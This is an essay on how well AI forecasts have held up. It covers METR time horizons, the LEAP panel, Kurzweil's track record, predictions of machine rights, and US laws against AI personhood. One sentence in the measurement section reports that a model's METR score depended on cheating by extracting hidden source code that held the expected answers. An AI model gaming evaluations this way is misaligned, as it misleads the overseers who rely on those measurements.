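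The end-2026 forecasts looked dated almost immediately. When the survey opened, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That is above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'. Unless METR revises the figure down, the public's median was too low, since a model passed it more than seven months before the end of the year.

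The two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. To get from 1.5 hours in April to the December medians, the horizon would have to double about every seven months for the experts and superforecasters, and every eight months for the public. That is close to the trend from 2019 through 2025, which Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts at a little less than two doublings a year. But if each group's eight-hour date means the middle of the year, the doublings after December would take about 15 months each on the superforecasters' medians, almost three years on the experts' and more than seven years on the public's.

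Few people can have expected such an abrupt slowdown. More likely, they answered the near-term question by extending a known trend and the distant one by picking a year that felt far enough away. Some may also have doubted that METR could keep measuring. Whatever the reason, the groups differed by nine years on one question and by half an hour on the other, so a reader who saw only one of them would get a misleading idea of how far apart laypeople and experts are.

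The doubt about measurement was reasonable. METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra, who works there, gives the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) based its capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

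Mythos Preview is still the highest point on the 80 percent chart that Ramez Naam reproduces in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also from November. Naam compares the charts with records of real work inside AI companies. He puts the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates of the METR horizon extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are roughly nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's figure, and six hours, or 41 times Google's.

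The eight-hour mark may already be within reach on METR's kind of task, four years before the experts' median date, while AI remains far from it on the work that OpenAI's and Google's researchers assign. Naam considers the shortfall on assigned work more important, but the benchmark result matters more for judging the LEAP forecasts, which are about METR's benchmark. A forecaster who said 2037 because real offices are messy may have understood AI well and still be wrong on this question, because it doesn't measure office work.

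### When a share of the panel is not a probability

The LEAP panel's organizers once misreported what their experts had forecast. In the first wave, they described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The organizers asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23 percent of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of it happening.

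The probability of rapid progress is different from the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid", as the pseudonymous forum writer titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. She should therefore expect a share of 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and think a quarter of his colleagues will call it rapid. He should answer 25 percent, although he gives rapid progress no chance.

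The best answer to the question depends on how the organizers score it. If they penalize the square of each error, the first expert should give the average share, 36 percent. If they penalize the size of the error, she should give the middle outcome, which is 20 percent because she thinks rapid progress is unlikely. titotal doubts that many people worked this out partway through a long survey with three and a half pages of scenarios. A superforecaster who took part admitted misreading the question. Nobody can now tell which answers were shares and which were probabilities, so the 23 percent can't be converted into either.

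After titotal and another forum user raised the problem, the Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers still defended the design. They argued that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question could never be scored, whereas anyone can count the panelists' votes. They also argued that forecasting one's peers helps separate a stubborn individual's opinion from the group's. titotal accepts the argument about scoring but would have asked for the probability first and then, separately, how the panel would vote.

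The error affected one of 18 questions, and the Institute says its main findings have other support. But this question was the closest to what most readers want to know, and so the most likely to be quoted. The correction also means that readers can't conclude, by comparing the public's average answer of 26 percent with the experts' answer, that the public was less cautious than usual. Laypeople may have expected rapid progress a little more than the experts did, but they may instead have expected the panel to be less accurate, or misread the question more often.

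The AGI question in Wave 8 also refers to the panelists' future opinion, but it asks for a real probability, namely that more than half of them will vote in agreement. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will be slow to acknowledge it should therefore give a later year.

### Who counts as an expert on rights for computers

Knowing AI well is little help in predicting when a parliament will pass a law, and lawyers are poorly placed to predict how AI will develop. An AI researcher may forecast legal rights for computers too early by assuming that the law will quickly follow the technology. A professor of company law knows what it takes to create a new kind of legal person, but may have the chatbots of 2023 in mind and rule out the change because nobody has yet had a strong reason to ask for it.

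General forecasting skill helps only partly. In 2021, 30 forecasters on Metaculus predicted what share of US adults in the AIMS survey would support legal rights for sentient AI. Their combined median was 15 percent, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 8 to 25 percent, but the actual share was 37.2 percent. Forecasting an opinion poll is also simpler than forecasting how a legislature will respond to one.

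Someone checking the 2029 claim should therefore ask each expert only about the part of it they know. AI researchers can estimate which abilities systems will have. Consciousness researchers can judge whether those abilities would be evidence of feeling, and public opinion researchers can judge whether voters would see them that way. People who have drafted bills or argued cases about legal personality can say which states might be willing to act and how quickly a willing state could do so. A superforecaster may be the best person to combine the answers, provided each expert has given a probability and stated the assumptions behind it.

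## Scoring earlier predictions and finding why they missed

Before trusting a forecaster's prediction for 2029, a reader can check how that person's earlier predictions turned out. Kurzweil is a good subject because his 1999 book makes well over a hundred statements about 2009 and about as many about 2019. Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI predictions at Oxford University, had volunteers score both sets. Anyone can score a forecaster the way he did, by splitting the text into single statements, fixing the date at which each had to be true, giving the statements to several judges, and letting them mark a statement as impossible to decide.

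### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Armstrong took 105 statements about 2019 from the book. Thirty-four volunteers marked them from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"), with 3 for "cannot decide". Twenty-four volunteers marked every statement, and the group made 3,078 judgements. About half of these were "false" and about 12 percent were "true".

The earlier test, in *Assessing Kurzweil*, used the same scale to score 172 statements about 2009. Nine volunteers marked the statements directly for Armstrong, and a second group did so through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points.

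| | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Kurzweil's predictions seem to get less accurate the further ahead he predicts, but the size of the decline in the table is uncertain. Among Armstrong's own volunteers, the share of "true" answers fell by 18 points between the two years. Yet the two groups that marked the same 2009 statements differed by 12 points. If the stricter Youtopia group is the right comparison, the decline is only 6 points.

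Judges also disagreed about individual statements. The marks for a 2019 statement had an average standard deviation of 0.97, where 0 means complete agreement and 2 means that half the judges chose "true" and half "false". One judge's mark could easily be a full point from the group's average. The judges agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Armstrong's own trial, on ten randomly chosen 2009 statements, gave Kurzweil a better result than either group of volunteers did. Armstrong judged five at least partly true and four at least partly false, and couldn't classify one.

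Fixing the date mattered because the volunteers scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 in 2020. He had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely by 2019, and the pandemic had just made both temporarily true. Armstrong had told the volunteers to judge the world as it was in 2019, so Kurzweil got no credit for changes caused by the pandemic.

Some statements can't be scored well. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 it would be "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialized regions, each with its own wiring. Many judges chose "cannot decide". One reader pointed out that scientists had known about specialized regions for more than a century, so the sentence was hardly a forecast. An author who mixes enough such statements with daring ones can get a respectable score even if the daring ones all fail, so it helps to mark separately which statements were already true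 or widely expected when the author made them.

That is difficult to do in hindsight. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls even 30 percent much better than chance, but nobody knows what score chance would give on claims such as those about computers in jewellery. It would be better to compare the predictions with what other people expected at the time. One reader of the results remembered reading the 1999 book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies with notes like these would make an excellent baseline. For predictions published now, it would be enough to ask a group of non-experts which ones they accept, then compare their scores with the predictor's in ten years.

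### Why Kurzweil's own marks are higher

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counts the first two groups as successes and reports a success rate of 86 percent, about twice the figure from Armstrong's volunteers.

Part of the difference comes from how people divide the text. In 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the book and claimed 102 of them as correct or essentially correct, according to science journalist John Rennie's IEEE Spectrum essay *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Armstrong counted 172. One passage says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, though local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer who marked the two halves separately gave one "false" and one "true", for a score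 of 50 percent. Someone who treats the passage as a single claim about intelligent roads gives it zero. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because one wrong statement counts as four mistakes if three others depend on it.

Kurzweil was also more generous about dates. He counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, arguing that the book described decades rather than single years. Without that allowance, he would still have rated 78 percent of his predictions correct.

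Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Kurzweil read his own words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he counted phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves as meeting that description. He had also predicted that people would commonly use three-dimensional chips, and he counted the ones in image sensors. His own essay quotes analysts who expected one important type of these chips to have 6 percent of the semiconductor market by 2015, six years after the deadline. Yet when a critic objected that hardly anyone wore displays that project images onto the eye, Kurzweil replied that he had never said they would be common. Rennie complains that Kurzweil rejects literal readings when they count against him and insists on them when they help.

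The judges could be wrong too. Kurzweil had predicted telephones that translate speech. None was on sale in early June 2009, but by December people could choose between several apps, and a volunteer who had never heard of them would have marked the prediction false. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that ordinary readers are unaware of the latest products, while Kurzweil overestimates how widespread they are. Kurzweil also complained, fairly, about critics who list only his failures, as one blogger did with seven predictions out of 108. Scoring every statement deals with that complaint, and the result is not humiliating. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls Kurzweil's predictions "surprisingly good" but his self-assessment very inaccurate.

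### Earlier dates for machine rights

Only a few people have predicted when machines will get rights. Some of the dates attributed to them are attached to claims they never made, so scorers need to check the original text before scoring a prediction.

In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah forecast that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. If the end of the range is the deadline, the forecast remains open for another twelve years. But *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduces a range to its midpoint. By that rule the forecast was for 2025 and has failed. Anyone who quotes a range should choose a rule before checking what happened.

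Two firms, Outsights and Ipsos MORI, wrote the well-known British study of 2006 for a government programme that looked ahead to 2056. In the commentary *The Rights of Robot*, the roboticist Winfield (2007) puts the study's length at a little over 700 words and summarizes it as saying that if robots gain artificial intelligence, there may be calls to grant them human rights. The study gave this a likelihood of one star out of three and a timescale of 21 to 50 years or more. An Associated Press story, *study citizen robots will want rights* (2006), adds that the study did not address how likely anyone was to develop a robot that wanted rights, so the one-star rating may apply to the legal scenario and not to the technology.

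Ipsos MORI and Outsights were careful to call all of this "horizon scanning", an attempt to list things that might happen, rather than a prediction, according to the radio report *Robots have rights too!* (Beard, 2006). Two days later, a trade magazine ran the story under the headline *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* (2006) and opened by saying this was about 50 years away.

The headline's claim could still come true by about 2056. The study's own scenario, whose earliest date was 2027, seems to have arrived early. The European Parliament debated a legal status for robots in 2017, and Blake Lemoine tried to find a lawyer for a chatbot in 2022. The match isn't exact, because neither case involved a robot with human-level intelligence. Still, anyone who read the study as saying that nobody would raise the subject for twenty years would have expected the debate too late.

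The 2020 date attributed to the bioethicist Glenn McGee comes from a misreading. In his magazine column *A Robot Code of Ethics*, McGee reports that a South Korean ministry hoped to put a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020 and expected these robots to develop "strong intelligence". The ministry was wrong, but McGee was only reporting its hopes. In the long extract in Bioethics Today's *a code of ethics for robots*, he asks whether laws should protect robots and whether such laws would be meant to serve the robots or to preserve human dignity. He gives no date for such laws.

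An old copy of the Wikipedia article *Ethics of artificial intelligence* may explain the origin of the running example, legal rights for computers by 2029. The article mentions the rights that robots might have and says that experts disagree about how soon detailed laws will be needed. It then says that McGee "reports that sufficiently humanoid robots may appear by 2020" and that Kurzweil "sets the date at 2029". Both dates refer to the machines, but because the passage is about rights, a hurried reader would naturally take them as dates for the laws.

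| Forecast | What it actually dated | Period | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNally and Inayatullah, 1988 | Robots have rights | 2013–2038 | Open, or failed if the midpoint counts |
| British study, 2006 | Calls for robots to have human rights, if they gain AI | 2027–2056 or later | Similar calls came before the period began |
| Trade magazine's version of the study, 2006 | Robots get the same rights as humans | About 2056 | Open |
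| South Korean ministry, reported by McGee | A robot with "strong intelligence" in every household | 2015–2020 | Failed |
| Winfield, 2007 | Negligible chance of human rights for robots within 20–50 years | To 2057 | Open |

Winfield's forecast should be checked as carefully as the optimistic ones. His main argument, that robots were about as intelligent as insects and human-level intelligence was a very long way off, has weakened considerably since 2007. Progress in AI does not weaken his other argument, that even an eloquent robot would not win rights quickly, because governments still violate human rights that thinkers set out more than 200 years ago.

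### Always about twenty years away

While Kurzweil's score describes one unusual forecaster, Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns across many. They used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two Singularity Institute researchers had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. Dates fifty years apart were common, even among experts.

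Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. They found no support for the first, that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. They found some support for the second, that forecasters always place AI 15 to 25 years away. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34 percent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 percent). Such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the forecaster's current career.

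Armstrong and Sotala also claim that expert predictions are indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from 15 predictions that had already failed. The samples are too small to support such a strong claim. With 62 experts and 33 non-experts, the 5-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 20 points, so a substantial difference could go unnoticed. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge that experts might be more accurate even if both groups tend to look equally far ahead. The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed because the failed group was bound to contain mostly predictions that looked only a short way ahead. A forecast made in 1970 for 2050, for example, could not have failed by 2012.

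The data have other weaknesses. Armstrong alone decided how to read phrases such as "within thirty years", which might mean a range or a deadline. The database contains predictions that people chose to publish, and AI Impacts later found that such predictions give earlier dates than surveys do.

Even if forecasters habitually answer "twenty years," the next such answer could still be right. In 1960 that answer meant about 1980, and in 1990 it meant about 2010. In 2012 the range of 16 to 25 years meant 2028–2037, which is still ahead. A forecaster who always gives the same interval will be wrong for decades and then, if AI arrives, right once. Armstrong and Sotala conclude that people should be much less certain about any date, which makes both early and late arrivals more plausible.

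Armstrong and colleagues had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the data. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do best on repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI are forecasting a machine that has never existed, and they usually get no feedback. Professional standing doesn't make up for this. Armstrong and colleagues describe the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, the 1956 meeting that launched AI research, as wildly inaccurate, though it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, was much closer to the truth with his criticism of AI.

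### Why dates come too early

Forecasters often mistake a trend in hardware for a trend in how people use it. By Kurzweil's own account, the price of computing kept falling on schedule through 2008, but he also expected people in that period to wear at least a dozen networked computers, which hardly anyone wanted. Similarly, the technology for video meetings was good enough for years before the pandemic led offices and schools to rely on it. Hardware trends can also be a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", a new idea that nobody can schedule. Faster chips come from grind, so a date for AI based on them holds only if no missing insight is needed, an assumption many forecasters never defend.

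Predictions also come out too early when they need several things to happen together. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 pupils would have computers weighing less than a pound and use them mainly by voice and stylus, while software did the teaching and teachers looked after motivation and well-being. He was right that schools would use more technology, but the full prediction required engineers, parents and teachers to change at once. Because probabilities multiply, three independent developments must each have about a 79 percent chance for all three to have a 50 percent chance of happening together. People who estimate a date for each part and report the average will almost always be too early.

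Undefined terms make it hard to show that a predicted date was too early. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that "by 2010 computers will disappear". Rennie points out that if this means small devices will take over many of a computer's functions, it had already happened, since many people in the room probably had such a device in their pockets. If it means that images appear directly on the retina and people talk to virtual personalities, it had not happened by 2010. This ambiguity lets a forecaster make the bold claim in a lecture and defend the modest one afterwards.

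Public bodies move more slowly than the electronics industry, so predictions that depend on them take longer to come true. A company can release a new phone every year, but the intelligent roads that Kurzweil expected by 2009 require a government to choose a standard, find the money and build them. Machine rights would require at least as much from public bodies, and would also face the resistance that Winfield describes.

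Forecasters may also gain from an exciting date. When Rennie wrote, Kurzweil earned large speaking fees, and the university he had helped to found charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on technologies that advance exponentially. The trade magazine that turned the British study into a promise of robot rights had an obvious reason to prefer a definite headline to an uncertain one. A financial incentive doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong, and it sometimes encourages honesty. For example, Kurzweil bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass as human by 2029, so he loses the bet if his date is too early.

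### When forecasters are too cautious

Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests of ability. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

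| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 percent does sometimes happen, so the olympiad result alone would not show that either group forecast badly. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. If the four outcomes were unrelated, the chance of all of them occurring would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they are closely related, because the same general advance in AI raised every score. It is therefore fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of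 AI, rather than four separate ones, and that the superforecasters' mistake was larger.

The superforecasters and experts were less cautious about climate technology, and both overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A reader who wants to correct for a group's bias therefore needs to know its record on the subject in question, because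 errors on different subjects can cancel out in its overall score.

The tournament's short-range scores give little help in identifying the best long-range forecasters. People who did well on the resolved questions did not share a particular view of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that trends would continue.

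In an earlier contest, run in 2021 by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022. Many considered anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was far out in the tail of what they had thought possible. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle.

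Accounts of these contests differ on who did worst. *The AI Risk Spectrum* claims that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that superforecasters made the largest errors, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters had not. The results of the later tournament fit the second account better.

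Forecasters know about these failures but still repeat them. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent within weeks of the survey closing.

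A reader's comment under that report makes the leap look smaller. The test set had only 15 hard problems, so 33 percent means five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but different ones, for a total of three. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models had between them. Each extra problem solved raises the score by almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecasts were still too low, but we can't tell much from this result alone about how many years off they were.

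These misses are a reason to predict an earlier date for a technical milestone, but not to make the predicted date of a law earlier by the same number of years.

### Have capability forecasts aged better than social ones?

If AI capabilities arrive faster than experts expect while institutions lag, Kurzweil's technical forecasts should have been more accurate than his social ones. His record only partly fits this pattern. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, reviewing the 2019 predictions in 2020, thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition, automatic translation in everyday conversation and the wide use of neural networks had all come true, some only just in time. Few people in 1999 would have expected these advances from the methods then in use. But his technical forecast about carbon nanotube chips was completely wrong.

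Kurzweil's social forecasts are just as uneven. Rennie doubts the one about classrooms, and the judges marked remote meetings and teaching as false for 2019. But the debate about machine rights began, if anything, earlier than he predicted. Another reader of Armstrong's data ran a statistical search for what separated the good predictions from the bad ones and found no clear pattern. Sorting predictions into capability and social ones is probably too crude. Kurzweil did well on what software would be able to do and badly on what people would wear, buy or reorganize their lives around, but people began discussing machine rights without much progress in software or much change in how they lived.

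The Turing test forecast has the closest deadline of the capability forecasts, and whether it comes true depends heavily on the terms of the test. Alan Turing expected programs to fool about 30 percent of judges by 2000, which was too early. Kurzweil's date is 2029, and his bet with Kapor is still open. Fooling a casual user for five minutes is much easier than passing the two-hour test in the stricter Metaculus question. A headline that AI has "passed the Turing test" is therefore evidence about Kurzweil's forecast only if it comes with the length of the conversation, the instructions to the judges and the share of judges fooled.

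Armstrong has suggested checking the 2019 predictions again in 2029 and 2039. If most of them are true by 2029, Kurzweil had the order of events right but his dates were about ten years too early. If they take until 2039, he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. One reader gave the first theory a probability of about 15 percent and the second about 25 percent, which leaves 60 percent for the chance that no single correction works. The first theory would move the predictions in the chapter on 2029 to 2039, and the second would move them to 2059. Neither theory fits the chapter's legal predictions, because the debate about machine rights came earlier than predicted.

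## Checking whether the law is moving

Anyone can check a prediction about law against public records, because legislatures and courts publish what they do. An event's significance depends on its legal force and on whether it moves the law towards or away from rights for machines. The table ranks events by force, strongest first.

| Event | What it changes | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| A constitution, a statute in force or a final judgment | Binds courts and officials | The official text and the date it took effect |
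| A bill that one chamber has passed | Nothing yet | The other chamber's vote and the signature |
| A bill that a member has introduced | Nothing yet | The last recorded action and the end of the session |
| A parliamentary resolution | Usually nothing, though it may prompt a bill | The government's reply |
| An official announcement | Nothing without a legal act behind it | A decree or an entry in a register |
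| A scholar's argument | Nothing until a court or legislature accepts it | Judgments that rely on it |

A court can also call someone a "person" without granting them any rights. In 1859 the US chief justice, Roger Taney, held that an enslaved woman named Amy was a "person" under a federal law against stealing mail. This allowed the government to punish her, but she remained property. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites the case while explaining the legal scholar Visa Kurki's "bundle theory", which treats legal personhood as a cluster of separate powers, protections and duties, such as owning property, suing and answering for crimes. No single one is necessary or sufficient. A headline that a court has "treated an AI as a person" could therefore describe a ruling that only allows the AI to be fined.

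### Sophia's citizenship

Saudi Arabia announced at a technology investment conference in October 2017 that it had granted citizenship to the robot Sophia. According to Liebman, the government has never released any document to support this, so nobody can show that the announcement had any legal effect. A real grant would have produced a decree or an identity number. It would also have forced officials to decide whether Sophia's maker, Hanson Robotics, could still sell or dismantle the robot.

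Company announcements need the same check. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm said it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. The program had no such position under Hong Kong law, and the managing partner later conceded that the firm had merely treated it as a board member with observer status. Such stories can still influence legislators. Two Tennessee Republicans cited robots appointed as chief executives among their reasons for filing a bill to exclude AI from the legal definition of a person, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

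### What became of "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 only asked the European Commission to consider six possible ways to deal with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last on the list was a specific legal status for robots, with the qualification "in the long run".

The Commission never proposed it. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on liability found no need for it. The Parliament then changed its position. In an October 2020 resolution on AI liability, it stated that giving AI systems legal personality was not necessary.

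EU law has since followed that approach. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and holds manufacturers responsible for its defects. These laws address much of the problem that led to the 2017 request without creating a new kind of legal person. An account that cites that request as a step towards machine rights is incomplete unless it also mentions that the Parliament reversed its position within four years.

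### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software in the United States could gain most of a company's legal powers under existing law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of business whose owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
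2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the company carries on without members.

The company could then own property, make contracts and sue, with the program making every decision.

Critics object that many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern replies that an operating agreement may be able to override that rule, or that two such companies could own each other. Critics also doubt that a court would read the statutes so literally, since the legislators who passed them were thinking of businesses run by people. Because Bayern's argument depends on his reading of the statutes, a single ruling against it or a short amendment could defeat it.

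State bans on AI personhood may leave this route open. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay against such bans, points out that they don't address whether non-persons can run a corporation. If this route worked, it still wouldn't count towards the property version of the 2029 claim, which excludes such companies. It might make that version less likely, because a business that can get what it wants through an LLC has little reason to lobby for a new kind of legal person.

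### States that have ruled out AI personhood

AI Frontiers counts 12 US states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four that have enacted one.

| State | Enacted | Wording on AI | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Prohibition |
| North Dakota | 2023 | A general definition of "person" for the state's code | Definition |
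| Utah | 2024 | Government "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Prohibition |
| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI, software, hardware or any machine | Definition |

The four texts differ, although AI Frontiers describes them all as bans. Liebman explains that North Dakota's legislators replaced the ban in their original bill with a definition before passing it. Tennessee's law is also a definition. The original bill would have defined "life" and "natural person" too, but the Senate cut it to one sentence in April 2026, as LegiList's *SB 837* shows. A definition governs how courts read the existing code, and a later statute could give "person" a wider meaning for its own purposes.

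The two prohibitions also differ. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) doesn't define personhood, so a court might have to decide whether a single right, such as holding a bank account, amounts to it. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other person, which rules out a status like a company's as well as one like a human being's. Utah's ban on recognizing personhood may also matter, because Chesterman expects that if one country made AI systems legal persons, others would probably recognize them, and Utah's courts apparently could not.

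None of this clearly rules out the protection version of the claim. Idaho denies personhood to AI and animals in the same sentence, but it also has a law against cruelty to animals, so a similar law for AI systems remains possible.

Idaho's law also shows how fast a legislature can act. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told a committee that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans and called her bill "proactive". Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which include humans, so she returned six days after its first hearing with a version about "nonhuman animals". She introduced that version on 1 March 2022, and the governor signed it on 31 March. A legislature that wanted to give AI systems a right could do so just as quickly, so the absence of such a bill in 2026 does not rule out a law by 2029.

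Large majorities have voted for these bills. Idaho's lower house voted 50 to 17 in favour, Utah's voted 58 to 11 (*Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*), and Tennessee's voted 93 to 2 (FastDemocracy). The share in favour rose from 75 to 84 to 98 percent, though different states are hard to compare. The early bills were mainly about animals and nature, with AI almost an afterthought, but newer ones deal with AI directly.

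Many of the newer bills go further than the four laws. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient", and Missouri's *HB 1769* would do the same for all purposes under state law and bar them from marriage. Under a law like this, proof that a machine had feelings would not help it in court. Neither bill was among the four that AI Frontiers listed as enacted on 1 September 2026. Ohio's will lapse if legislators don't pass it before their two-year session ends on 31 December.

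A bill that passes one chamber by a wide margin may also fail to become law. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists the last action as 21 April and shows no final vote. By June the sponsor was talking about bringing back "some of these ideas" in future bills, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

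Commentary can be out of date, so it is no substitute for the official record. A late-June article in The Regulatory Review lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although it had become law on 28 April, making it the newest of the four laws.

A court could still strike one of them down. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which seeks legal rights for animals, sued Utah, arguing that legislators can't dictate legal conclusions to judges. Davis reports that the state asked the court to dismiss the case that March, and The Regulatory Review described it as still pending in June 2026. If the group wins, Utah's judges will be able to consider AI personhood again, but the ruling won't give any AI system a right.

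These laws are weak evidence about the world as a whole. The 2029 claim comes true if even one country, state or province grants computers legal rights, and a ban in Utah doesn't bind Estonia or Dubai. The laws do show which way elected politicians in the United States have moved when the issue has come up.

### Thaler's machines as author and inventor

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tried for years to have his programs named as creators. He applied to register a picture, listing one program as its author, and filed patent applications around the world naming another, DABUS, as the inventor.

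| Place and subject | Outcome |
|---|---|
| United States, copyright | An appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026 |
| United States, patents | An appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2023 |
| United Kingdom, patents | The Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023 |
| Australia, patents | One judge agreed with him in 2021, and a larger panel reversed the decision in 2022 |
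| South Africa, patents | The patent office granted a patent naming DABUS in 2021 |

South Africa granted a patent that lists DABUS as the inventor, but the patent belongs to Thaler, so it didn't give the machine a right, as people sometimes claim. The country's patent office checks that the forms are in order but doesn't examine the substance of an application.

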